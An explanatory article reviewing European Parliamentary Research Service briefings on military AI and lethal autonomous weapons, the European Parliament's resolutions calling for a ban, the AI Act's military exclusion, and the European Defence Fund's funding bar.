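# European Parliamentary Research Service briefings on military artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapons

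## What the Parliament's research service has published on military AI

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the European Parliament's in-house research department, has written background papers on EU policy for the Parliament's members since November 2013. Its main paper on military artificial intelligence is *Defence and artificial intelligence* (April 2025), by the analyst Sebastian Clapp. It surveys how armed forces use the technology, what governments spend on it and how they might regulate it. Clapp's *Military drone systems in the EU and global context* followed in May 2025.

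Military AI includes many systems that don't fire weapons, such as software that sorts satellite images or schedules repairs. Most of the political argument is about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

### EPRS and its formats

The service says in *About EPRS* that its mission is to give members, their staff and sometimes committees "independent, objective and authoritative analysis". By its own count, it publishes nearly 1,000 papers a year. *Selected recent publications* (2018) describes four main formats. "At a glance" notes give a quick overview of a topic, briefings give a general overview of a policy or law, and in-depth analyses and studies go into more detail. Dunn (2016), writing for library users at the University of Leicester, said that notes were then two pages long, briefings up to 12 and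 in-depth analyses up to 36.

Clapp's AI paper is a briefing and runs to the full twelve pages, which helps explain why it gives China's and Russia's military AI only one paragraph each. Original estimates belong in the longer formats, so Clapp cites a 2024 EPRS study, which estimated that European countries lose €18 billion to €57 billion a year by not spending their defence money together.

Under the standard disclaimer in EPRS papers, authors are responsible for the content, and no opinion in it represents an official position of the Parliament, which states its views in resolutions that members vote on. The papers can still inform those resolutions. In a resolution on drones, the European Parliament (2026) listed Clapp's drone briefing among the documents it had taken into account and cited it on EU funding of the Eurodrone, a large surveillance aircraft.

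Other parts of the Parliament's administration also publish research, which readers easily confuse with the work of EPRS. The policy departments belong to separate directorates-general and supply committees with expert advice, often by commissioning outside specialists. One of them commissioned the study *Artificial Intelligence Diplomacy* (June 2021) from Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, for the Parliament's special committee on AI. Clapp lists it as a main reference, but it is not an EPRS paper. Papers from outside EPRS can also be called briefings. *Towards a Coherent EU Defence Investment Framework* (Matelly, 2026) is a briefing that the budget committee requested and the Directorate-General for Budgetary Affairs issued. All these papers are on the same Think Tank portal. The quickest way to tell them apart is by reference code, which begins with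 EPRS for Clapp's papers and with IPOL, for internal policies, for Franke's study.

### Autonomous weapons, human control and the law of war

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the usual description of an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A simple example is Israel's Harpy drone, which detects a radar transmitter and destroys it without anyone having picked out that particular radar beforehand.

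Other definitions centre on meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real influence over the selection and attack of targets. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. Most people would say that an officer who studies one vehicle on a screen, knows who lives nearby and can call off the strike has control. If the same officer approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation, a human is still involved, but it is far less clear that the officer decides anything.

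The choice of definition affects what a ban would cover. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. If a commander releases a Harpy over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships operate, the weapon meets SIPRI's description because nobody intervenes after launch. Under the Lieber Institute's wording, one could argue that the commander exercised enough control by choosing the place and time, so the weapon is not a LAWS.

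International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Its duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, so software that looks for rifles must not classify a farmer with a hunting gun as a soldier. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. An ammunition truck is a lawful target, but an attacker who sees it parked beside a full school bus may have to wait until one of them drives away.

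In the April briefing, Clapp slightly misstates this second rule as a duty to keep military action "proportionate to the threat". The correct test, which appears in the drone briefing a month later, is whether the attack would kill civilians out of proportion to what it would gain. A force under severe threat must still meet that test, and a force under little threat may use overwhelming firepower against an isolated enemy unit.

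### The April 2025 briefing

Clapp opens with Ukraine, which the briefing calls an "AI war lab" and the first international conflict in which both sides have developed and deployed AI for military purposes. The briefing lists uses in satellite and map data analysis, unmanned vehicles, training and cyber warfare, but does not describe how any one system was used in battle. Clapp is cautious about what the war proves. Experts disagree on whether AI will change the nature of war or only improve particular weapons. Clapp points out that tanks entered service in the First World War but armies realised their full potential only with the blitzkrieg of the Second, and that military AI may likewise need new doctrine, organisation and training before it reaches its own.

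The next part compares the United States, China and Russia. The US figures are the firmest. Unclassified AI investment by the Department of Defense rose from slightly over $600 million in 2016 to about $1.8 billion in 2024, with more than 685 projects under way, including Project Maven, which uses machine learning to go through surveillance data. For China, Clapp gives only a range for total defence spending, perhaps $330 billion to $450 billion in 2024, which is 40% to 90% above the official figure. The share that goes to research is unknown. Some analysts think the Chinese armed forces match or exceed the Pentagon's spending on AI, but that is a guess about a budget that Clapp's own sources call a "black box". Russia lags well behind both. It aimed to automate 30% of its military equipment by 2025, but Clapp, writing that year, doesn't say how close it had come.

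A separate passage covers private firms, because AI mostly moves from civilian developers to the military. One example is the partnership between OpenAI and the defence company Anduril to improve air defence against drones. Radar, the internet and satellite positioning, by contrast, began as military projects and later reached civilians.

On the EU itself, the briefing mostly describes funding programmes. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, sets aside 4% to 8% of its annual budget for disruptive technologies, including AI. An innovation scheme worth €2 billion supports start-ups and smaller firms, and in 2024 it awarded €225 million to about 400 companies. The European Defence Agency (EDA), through which member states coordinate their defence planning, does less visible work that may matter more in the long run. It wants to pool defence data across countries,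 define what makes a military AI system trustworthy and map out a common way to certify such systems, so that each army doesn't have to test the same software again.

The national examples are France and Germany. France published a military AI strategy in 2019, announced in March 2024 that it would redirect €2 billion of its 2024–2030 defence budget towards AI, and two months later set up a dedicated agency with a budget of €300 million. Germany's defence ministry wrote a concept paper in 2019. Clapp cites an expert who sees German efforts as aimed at helping the country's forces survive rather than making them more lethal. That view soon became outdated, as Euronews (2026) reported that in May 2026 Germany and Ukraine launched "Brave Germany", a programme that includes about 5,000 jointly made, AI-enabled strike drones.

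### The ethical arguments

The argument for military robots and one of the main arguments against them both rest on the premise that fewer soldiers die if machines do the fighting. Supporters see this as the benefit, and add that a machine follows its instructions without fear or anger. An ethicist in Clapp's survey sees it as a danger, because soldiers' deaths put political pressure on governments, and a government without that pressure may go to war more often. Both sides can be right about these effects. The dispute is over how many extra wars there would be and who would die in them, and Clapp gives no evidence on either question.

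The same ethicist objects that robots cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. Better sensors and software could weaken this objection. Accountability is harder to solve with technology, because even a system that rarely made mistakes would leave open who was responsible for them. If a drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the family on it, the commander can blame the software, the programmer can blame the way the army used it, and the manufacturer can point to the army's own acceptance tests.

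Clapp worries about escalation for two reasons. Low risk to a country's own troops makes the first use of force politically easier. Once fighting starts, automated systems on both sides may react to each other faster than anyone can check what they are doing. Human oversight would help with the second problem, but it would reduce the speed that made the systems attractive, and the briefing does not resolve this trade-off.

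In early 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its long-standing ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Human Rights Watch said the change could "complicate accountability" for life-and-death decisions. Google answered that businesses and democratic governments should work together on AI for national security.

The final parts of the briefing cover regulation, including the EU's AI Act, which excludes military uses, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They then describe the position of the Parliament, which accepts military AI in general but wants a ban on LAWS that lack meaningful human control.

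### The spending figures

Clapp compares the €14.4 billion a year that EU members spend on military research and development (R&D) with the €130 billion that the United States spends. Clapp calls the US figure ten times as much, though it is about nine times. Research and technology (R&T), the early part of R&D that later weapons build on, made up 1.4% of EU members' defence spending in 2023, below the 2% benchmark that ministers agreed in 2007.

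The European Defence Agency has since published two more rounds of data. The US figure in the table comes from its *Defence Data 2024-2025* (2025), and the European figures come from its *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026).

| Measure | Clapp, April 2025 | Later EDA data |
|---|---|---|
| EU military R&D | €14.4 billion a year | €17 billion in 2025; €20 billion projected for 2026 |
| US military R&D | €130 billion a year | about €138 billion in 2024 |
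| EU military R&T | €4 billion in 2023 | €6.5 billion in 2025 |
| R&T as a share of EU defence spending | 1.4% in 2023 | 1.6% in 2025 |

The agency recorded European R&D of €13 billion for 2024, less than Clapp's figure, which makes the American total more than ten times as large. Clapp's "ten times" was therefore about right for that year, though it doesn't match the numbers printed beside it. The gap narrowed in 2025, when the US budgeted about €134 billion, roughly eight times what EU members spent. Clapp has no R&D figure for China, but Heinz's *Can AGILE boost the EU’s defence readiness?* gives an estimate of €38 billion for 2024. That article is about a €115 million programme that the European Commission proposed in March 2026 to get AI, drones and similar technology into service faster.

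Total EU defence spending grew by 20% in 2025, to €418 billion, and R&T grew at the same pace, so its share stayed at 1.6%. Reaching the benchmark would have taken about €8.4 billion, some €1.9 billion more than the members reported. The true shortfall may be smaller, because several large spenders gave the European Defence Agency no R&T data. Governments are mostly buying existing equipment, with procurement at €115 billion, nearly seven times the R&D total.

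None of these sums measures spending on military AI alone, because R&D budgets also pay for engines, armour and missiles. Clapp's other well-known comparison is of private AI investment in 2023, which was €62.5 billion in the United States, about €9 billion in Europe (the EU and the United Kingdom) and €7.3 billion in China. These figures cover civilian AI of every kind, so they bear on defence only to the extent that armies draw on civilian technology, which Clapp argues they increasingly do. They show that Europe has less to draw on than the United States, but not how far European armies are behind in using AI. The briefing has no estimate of what EU governments together spend on military AI.

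### How far to trust the briefing

For EU policy, Clapp often links to the original documents, including the Defence Fund's regulation and the Parliament's resolutions. Elsewhere the briefing relies on other people's summaries. The two pages or so on the great powers link five times to a single overview of emerging military technologies by the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's rough counterpart to EPRS. The overview is careful, but relying on it gives European readers largely the view of China and Russia held by analysts in Washington. The ethics pages use weaker sources, including a university question-and-answer column, a *Forbes* article and a blog post by Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces.

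Clapp attributes conflicting views to "one expert", "another analyst" or "one ethicist" without naming them. The briefing covers a fair range of opinion and does not push the reader towards a side. But a member of the Parliament has to click through to learn whether a view belongs to a lawyer, a campaigner or a columnist, and Clapp rarely says which argument has better evidence. This restraint is understandable in a paper that has to serve every political group, though it leaves the hardest task, weighing the arguments, to the reader.

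There are small factual errors besides the ratio and the rule on proportionality. Clapp dates the adoption of the AI Act to December 2023, when negotiators reached a political deal. The Act was formally adopted in 2024, the year given in the drone briefing. Mistral is described as a "defence start-up", but it is a Paris company known for general-purpose language models.

According to the closing notice, the author used GPT@JRC, an AI tool from the European Commission's research centre, to improve readability, and reviewed any AI-generated content. Nothing marks which sentences the tool changed. The slips are of a kind that people make without AI, so they aren't evidence against the tool, but they are a good reason to check numbers and dates in the original document before quoting them.

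### The drone briefing and later papers

The May 2025 briefing is more specific about weapons. It reports, for instance, that the German company Helsing had a contract to supply Ukraine with 6,000 HX-2 strike drones, which resist jamming, fly up to 100 km and can operate in swarms under human control. It also attributes opinions more clearly, citing Franke's warning about Western dependence on Chinese-made civilian drones and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's argument that power plants can be lawful targets if the military advantage is clear and the civilian harm is not excessive. On EU funding, whole passages repeat the April text almost word for word, so agreement between the two papers on those points is not independent confirmation.

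Clapp distinguishes armed drones, which "allow human intervention", from LAWS, which "operate entirely autonomously", but the paper's own examples make this distinction less clear. It counts loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to hit, as drones, yet says they can seek out pre-designated targets autonomously. It also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which defines autonomous weapons only by whether they select and attack targets independently. By that definition, the same aircraft can be both an armed drone and an autonomous weapon, depending on its software and settings. The best-known suspected case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a United Nations report suggested may have operated autonomously in Libya in 2020. Clapp also treats this as only a possibility, and adds that no country has officially deployed fully autonomous drones at scale.

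The legal pages discuss surrender, which the April briefing leaves out. Citing ICRC guidance, Clapp writes that combatants should have the chance to give themselves up where possible, and a drone that strikes without warning hardly allows it. Operators who rely on video may also misread what they see, especially where fighters dress like civilians. Clapp also writes, misleadingly, that even strikes on combatants require an imminent threat and no alternative to lethal force. Human rights law sets roughly that standard for police, but in an armed conflict the law of war generally lets a force attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, unless they are surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of the fight.

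EPRS had already covered drones in a 2019 briefing, from which Clapp takes a diagram of drone types. Its 2026 defence papers have covered other subjects. In February it assessed the joint military projects that EU members run under Permanent Structured Cooperation and, according to the Atlas Institute's *Industrial Attrition*, found that most of those launched since 2017 were still in the design or execution phase. In June, *EU joint defence capability development* (Clapp, 2026) described how member states develop military equipment together, and in July, *New European security strategy* (Tóthová, 2026) set out the choices facing the Commission as it drafts that strategy. EPRS does not appear to have devoted a paper to military AI in 2026, so members looking for one will still find the April 2025 briefing.

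## What the Parliament has asked for since 2018

The Parliament first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in February 2014, four years before the earliest resolution that Clapp mentions. Members were reacting to the rise in drone strikes outside declared war zones, and most of the European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014) deals with those. Five political groups had agreed the wording in the European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). One of their demands was a ban on "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". The resolution passed by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions.

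In 2014 the Parliament called for a ban on weapons that could carry out strikes without human intervention. That ban would cover a Harpy drone, but not a system whose targets an officer approves at a hundred an hour, because even hasty approval is an intervention. Since 2018 the Parliament's test has instead been whether people have meaningful control. Under that test, the Harpy could be allowed and the other system banned.

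### The 2018 resolution

By 2018, autonomous weapons seemed closer to becoming a reality. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies had written to the United Nations, calling on governments to prevent an arms race. Psaledakis (2018) reported Human Rights Watch's view that the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom were all moving towards autonomous weapons. The Greens announced in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (Greens/EFA, 2018) that they had started the initiative in the Parliament. Six groups, from the left to the Eurosceptic EFDD, tabled a joint text, and members adopted it on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions.

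The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defines LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of choosing and attacking individual targets. The definition covers weapons ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight". It excludes remotely operated systems, such as armed drones flown by a pilot at a console. Members also stated that EU forces had no LAWS in service, so by the Parliament's account a ban would not have removed any weapons from European arsenals.

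Members asked the EU's governments and its foreign policy chief, the High Representative, for a common EU position ensuring human control over these functions, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn (2018), *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). They wanted it before the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss LAWS, met in November 2018, about two months later. They also asked for international negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", a demand campaigners quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. In a separate resolution on arms exports, the European Parliament repeated a call to ban exports of products used to develop or make such weapons.

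The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had first proposed a much milder text. Its draft, the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), did not call for a ban. It treated a weapon as autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to change its own logic, disregard its original task and alter its rules of engagement. Armies seem to have little reason to order such a weapon, and the definition would exclude the Harpy, which does what its makers intended. The draft also excluded defences against incoming missiles, munitions and aircraft, and warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could cost Europe its technological edge.

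The EPP draft included a test of meaningful control, which the definition in the joint text lacks. The operator had to be able to change the system's task or stop an attack to comply with IHL. An operator who had the means to do this but not enough time would presumably still have met the test.

### Mogherini's reply

The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018) records the groups' debate on the text the day before the vote, in which even the sponsors disagreed. Bogdan Zdrojewski, for the EPP, said that regulation must not end up blocking work on autonomous weapons, because that would harm Europe's security. Ana Gomes, for the Socialists and Democrats, wanted a binding common position that clearly prohibited the development of these weapons. Reinhard Bütikofer, for the Greens, argued that if such weapons existed, they would probably not stay in the hands of states.

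Anna Fotyga, whose European Conservatives and Reformists group was not among the sponsors, raised the sharpest doubt. She said that experts and NATO representatives had recently told the defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Fotyga thought the danger came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which tend not to obey international law, so a ban could become a tool of manipulation. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only democracies would keep, but a weaker one to negotiating a treaty, because states would also use the talks to settle how to check compliance.

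Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, answered for the EU. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reduced the speech to four points in EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018):

- International law, including IHL and human rights law, applies to all weapon systems.
- Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
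- The CCW is the right framework for regulating these weapons.
- Because the technology is dual-use, rules should not hamper civilian research.

The summary is close to the speech, though Mogherini presented much of this as what UN experts had agreed that month, in line with EU positions. The EEAS also claimed that the resolution reflected the EU's position. It did on human control, but the Parliament was about to vote for a ban, which was not among the four points.

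Mogherini did not reject a ban either. Member states held "different views on some issues", and she wanted them to settle the content of any rules before debating their legal form. Otherwise the result might be an "empty instrument" without the support of the states that mattered most. Neena Gill, a Socialist member, asked how the Commission and the EEAS defined meaningful human control, and what type and degree of control they had in mind. Mogherini replied that even the definition of LAWS was "not fully clear yet", and that technical work on human control had to come first.

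### The 2021 resolution

Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, was the rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting, for the resolution of 20 January 2021. The resolution covers courts, hospitals and self-driving vehicles as well as weapons, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*. Members wanted a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities and asked the Commission to assess what a moratorium on facial recognition would mean.

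According to Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, Lebreton's overall principle was that AI must remain "a tool used only to assist decision-making" or to help people act. Wahl (2021) noted in *EP Input on AI* that members applied this principle to every field, especially those run by the state, such as justice. A judge may use software to sort evidence but must still decide the case and give reasons.

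For military systems, the principle means that a human must always be able to correct, halt or disable the AI. The summary lists the situations members had in mind, including unforeseen behaviour, cyber-attacks and someone else capturing the technology. Autonomy does not relieve people of responsibility, and it must always be possible to identify who made the decision. Clapp adds that members wanted states to be legally accountable too.

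The duty to keep a means of halting the system is hard to meet when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Armies want autonomy partly so that a drone can continue its attack without that link, but nobody can then stop it.

Members repeated the call for a common position on LAWS and for negotiations on a prohibition, and they insisted on an EU-wide strategy against LAWS. But according to the summary, they also accepted LAWS "as a last resort", and as lawful only under strict human control. By the 2018 definition, a weapon under strict human control isn't a LAWS, so the passage makes sense only if "LAWS" now included any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, and the prohibition applied to those without meaningful human control.

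A stricter passage, which Tigner quotes, requires that a human always make "the decision to select a target and take lethal action". A commander who releases a Harpy without knowing which radar it will hit has arguably not made that decision. The text also prohibits making LAWS resemble people, so that nobody confuses humans with robots.

### Why the majority shrank

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstentions | Share in favour |
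|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones, 2014 | 534 | 49 | 10 | 90% |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | 566 | 47 | 73 | 82% |
| AI in civil and military uses, 2021 | 364 | 274 | 52 | 53% |

Tigner was wrong to call the 2021 result "overwhelming", because almost six times as many members voted against as in 2018. The share in favour had already fallen between 2014 and 2018, but only because more members abstained.

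The reasons are only partly on record. *Artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels defence news service B2, reported that some people still considered the position too weak. This suggests that part of the opposition wanted stricter rules, but it doesn't show how large that part was. Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work, lists amendments to the draft opinion on military AI both for and against stricter rules. One would have forbidden any AI system, military or not, from automatically deciding to end a human life. Another would have added a warning that authoritarian states would ignore Europe's rules and seek military superiority at its expense.

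The final vote also covered issues other than a ban. Members voted separately on seven paragraphs, four of them in two parts, before voting on the whole text. Someone who wanted LAWS prohibited could still have voted against the resolution over facial recognition, the courts or the "last resort" wording. Six groups had negotiated the 2018 text together, whereas Lebreton publicly presented the 2021 one as "the RN report", after the French far-right party National Rally, according to *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*. That label may have put some members off, but its use is not evidence that it did. A new Parliament had also taken office in 2019, so the two votes do not show the same people changing their minds.

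### What a resolution can change

None of these texts is law. In foreign and defence policy, the Council of national governments decides by unanimity, and the Parliament can neither force nor block a decision. A resolution can prompt officials to explain their position. Mogherini came to the chamber and promised to take members' positions into "full consideration", and the Commission sent a formal response to the 2021 resolution. Campaigners can also cite a resolution, as Stop Killer Robots did when it urged EU governments to heed the 2018 vote and start negotiating a treaty.

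The Parliament has more power over money, because it passes the EU's budget and funding laws jointly with the Council. In its 2018 resolution, it therefore recalled its stance in negotiations on an EU defence industry programme and promised a similar one on the later European Defence Fund. Sabine Lösing, of the left-wing GUE/NGL group, complained in the debate that the Parliament's negotiator had already allowed funding for autonomous weapons, against the wishes of the majority.

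A common position would have gone further than a joint statement. The EU's common position on arms exports, for example, obliges every government to check export licences against the same criteria. But any single government could have blocked one on LAWS, and Gomes named France and the United Kingdom as reluctant, pointing to their nEUROn and Taranis combat drone projects. The United Kingdom lost its veto when it left the EU in 2020, but France kept its own.

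The Council missed the Parliament's deadline. Members were still calling for the position's "urgent adoption" in January 2021, and the Council does not appear to have adopted one since. The Parliament had similarly asked for a common position on armed drones in 2014, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) noted that it had raised the need for one several times since.

The EU has still managed to speak jointly at the UN talks. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The EU and emerging technologies* quotes the EU representative's statement, made in 2023 and repeated in 2024, that humans must make the decisions on the use of force, control their weapons and remain accountable. The statement repeats the second of Mogherini's 2018 points almost word for word. The consortium adds that the EU's delegation did not want to go as far as the Parliament. The EU's institutions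 also did not settle the definition. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards comprehensive regulation* (2025) found none in the texts that EU legislative bodies had adopted after July 2023, and returned to the Parliament's 2018 wording.

### From 2022 to 2026

The Parliament returned to the subject in 2022, in the final report of its special committee on AI, for which military uses were a side issue. According to Clapp, the committee expressed concern about LAWS without meaningful human control and advocated international regulation to prevent their misuse. This is a weaker demand than prohibition, though the weaker wording may be Clapp's rather than the Parliament's. The committee also worried that the EU was falling behind other powers in AI, including its military uses, and wanted cooperation with NATO.

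On 18 June 2026, members passed a resolution condemning Russia's drone incursions into the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament condemns Russia’s drone incursions in the EU* (2026). The European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026) reports that a week later they backed a draft law designed for the kind of fast, low-cost military innovation that the war in Ukraine had made critical.

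Faster innovation can weaken the human control that members also want. If an army rushes target-recognition software into service and most of its suggestions turn out to be wrong on the battlefield, operators have to check every suggestion to keep control, and so gain little speed from the software.

In the most recent vote, on 12 November 2026, members adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that they called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The article doesn't mention weapons. Applying that model to autonomous weapons would fit oddly with the Parliament's earlier demands for a ban that binds all states alike, because the nuclear treaty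 let five states keep their arsenals while forbidding everyone else to build one.

### Is the Parliament "rather open" to military AI?

Clapp describes the Parliament as "rather open to military AI use" but says it wants LAWS without meaningful human control prohibited. The Parliament's 2021 position supports the first point. Members called AI an opportunity to improve Europe's security and wanted to promote it in military logistics. They also said that defence AI should be accountable, fair, traceable, reliable and governable. This list is nearly the same as the US Defense Department's own principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), which also suggests that the Parliament was not hostile to military AI.

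The second half describes the texts accurately but makes the Parliament's position sound firmer than it is. Clapp writes that the Parliament has "consistently" urged a prohibition but doesn't give the votes, and the 2021 resolution passed with only 53%. The briefing also leaves out the "last resort" passage. With that passage included, the Parliament's position is to ban only weapons that people don't control, which would permit some systems that many would call autonomous. Which weapons would be banned depends on what counts as meaningful control, the question that Gill put to Mogherini in 2018.

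## How EU law treats military AI

The Parliament's resolutions are not binding, but some EU laws affect the weapons it wants banned. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to military AI, but the rules of the EU's defence funding programmes bar funding for certain autonomous weapons.

### What the AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose of each sale or use, so the same software can fall outside the Act when an army runs it and within the Act when a police force does.

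The word "exclusively" stops companies from avoiding the Act by also selling to an army. If a firm sells the same image-recognition product to armies and airports, the product has to comply because it also has a civilian purpose. The armies can still use it without following the Act's rules for users.

Whether the Act applies depends on what the AI is used for, not on the kind of organisation using it. A private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army is outside the Act. French gendarmes belong to the armed forces, but the Act applies to them when they use AI to investigate burglaries. Clapp's description of the Act as focusing "solely on commercial AI" is too narrow, because the Act also covers many public bodies.

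The Act normally applies to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output. Article 2(3) exempts the provider if they use that output only for military, defence or national security purposes, as when an EU army buys satellite image analysis from an American firm.

*Recital 24*, a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the legal reasons for the exclusions. National security is excluded because Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence uses, the recital cites the same article and adds that national and common EU defence policies are subject to public international law, which includes IHL. According to the recital, international law is therefore the more appropriate framework for these uses. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals alone create no duties.

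### One model, three buyers

Suppose a company trains a model to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and sells it only to an army for use on its drones. The AI Act applies to neither of them, so the company doesn't have to document its training data or build in human oversight to the Act's standard. The army must still obey international humanitarian law (IHL), and all EU countries have joined a treaty that requires them to check whether any new weapon would be lawful.

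Two years later, the company sells the same model to border police. Border control is not a military purpose, so the Act now applies. Under recital 24, whoever uses a military system for another purpose must make sure it complies. The Act classes most AI that detects or identifies people in border control as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties would probably not apply to a version that recognised only lorries.

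The police would not have to meet the high-risk rules yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the start date for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline is later for models already on sale by then, unless their design changes significantly.

Suppose the company first built the model to count cars for road planners. It must follow the rules for that civilian product, which are probably very few. An army can buy the model and retrain it to find tanks, and the Act doesn't cover that use. If the company makes a separate version only for armies, the Act doesn't apply to it.

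The Act thus adds duties when a military system moves into civilian use and removes them when a civilian system moves into military use. Clapp points out that AI mostly moves from civilian developers to the military, so the Act removes duties more often than it adds them.

The hardest cases are those where the purpose is unclear. Border police who use the model to look for smugglers are enforcing the law, but if they are looking for foreign saboteurs, their government may call it national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that national and public security are hard to separate in practice, and that the Act leaves the boundary between them uncertain.

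The same analysis contends that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when the United Kingdom made telecoms companies pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. Article 2(3), by contrast, exempts companies from the AI Act if they work exclusively for that purpose, so a future ruling could narrow the exception.

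### How the exclusion came about

The European Commission's original proposal in 2021 excluded AI systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes" where that use belonged solely to the EU's common foreign and security policy (quoted in ECNL, 2022). ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, objected that neither the proposal nor the treaty articles on that policy defined "military purposes". The final Act added defence and national security to the exclusion but defined none of the three terms.

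Clapp, citing a paper from the French think tank IRIS, reports that some governments, notably France's, pushed for exemptions during the negotiations to preserve Europe's strategic autonomy (its ability to act without depending on others). The Commission's draft already contained the military exclusion, so France's push cannot be its origin, but it may help explain why the final clause is wider. Verfassungsblog dates that clause to the final stages of the talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

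Those talks ended in the December 2023 agreement, which Clapp mistakes for the Act's adoption. The Parliament voted on the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May (European Union, 2024, preamble). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Clapp also writes that the Parliament endorsed the Act in 2023, but members only approved their negotiating position that June.

The July 2026 regulation that delayed the high-risk rules is the main amendment to the Act so far. It left Article 2(3) unchanged, but rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

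### Should the EU have common rules?

Clapp cites analysts at the think tanks CEPS and Carnegie who want the EU to regulate military AI despite the exclusion. One proposal is to copy the AI Act's risk levels. Software that schedules lorry repairs might then face almost no rules, software that proposes targets would need testing and human oversight, and weapons beyond human control might be illegal.

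The argument for common rules is partly practical. Civilian and military AI increasingly use the same technology, and EU countries already develop weapons together. If three countries build a drone together and each has its own rule on when the drone may attack without human approval, the engineers have to follow the strictest rule or produce three versions. The drone's effects would also cross borders.

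Opponents reply that defence is a national matter. The treaty clearly supports them on national security but is more mixed on defence. Recital 24 of the AI Act refers to a common EU defence policy, and the EU already passes laws on the defence industry. However, the EU could not simply extend the Act to armies, because the Act rests mainly on the power to regulate the internal market, and the treaty rules out ordinary legislation in foreign and defence policy. Common rules on how armies use AI would therefore probably need every government's agreement. Conditions on EU funding are much easier to pass because they need only the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments.

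In another reply, an expert quoted by Clapp claims that the Act "clearly states" strategic autonomy as one of its objectives, and infers that Europeans won't restrict military AI. The Act's stated purposes are to improve the internal market, promote trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation, with no mention of strategic autonomy. Governments may well have had it in mind, but recital 24 does not give it as a reason for the exclusion.

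Critics of regulation also fear that Europe would fall behind. Clapp cites analysts who think the AI Act could stifle innovation, but their complaint is about civilian rules. Military rules might also stifle innovation, though not necessarily as much. Common rules might even save time, which is the aim of the European Defence Agency's work on certification.

Clapp suggests that the Act may still influence military AI through technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as drones. Drones are a weak example because aviation safety law governs much of the civilian drone market, and the AI Act mostly leaves matching requirements to be added to that law. Any influence on military drones would have to come first through aviation law and then through the civilian market.

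### The bar on funding autonomous weapons

The European Defence Fund (EDF) has about €9.5 billion to spend from 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the fund, bars it from supporting projects to develop anything that international law prohibits. The article also bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they choose and attack, but only as regards "strikes against humans". The fund may still support early-warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

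The Parliament was responsible for this rule. Turek (2024) traced the rule's history in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. The Commission's proposal mentioned weapons without human control only in its preamble. Members of the Parliament added a ban on funding such weapons to the law itself, using the definition from their 2018 resolution, and all 27 governments voted for the final regulation. Turek calls it the first binding law agreed between states that deals explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

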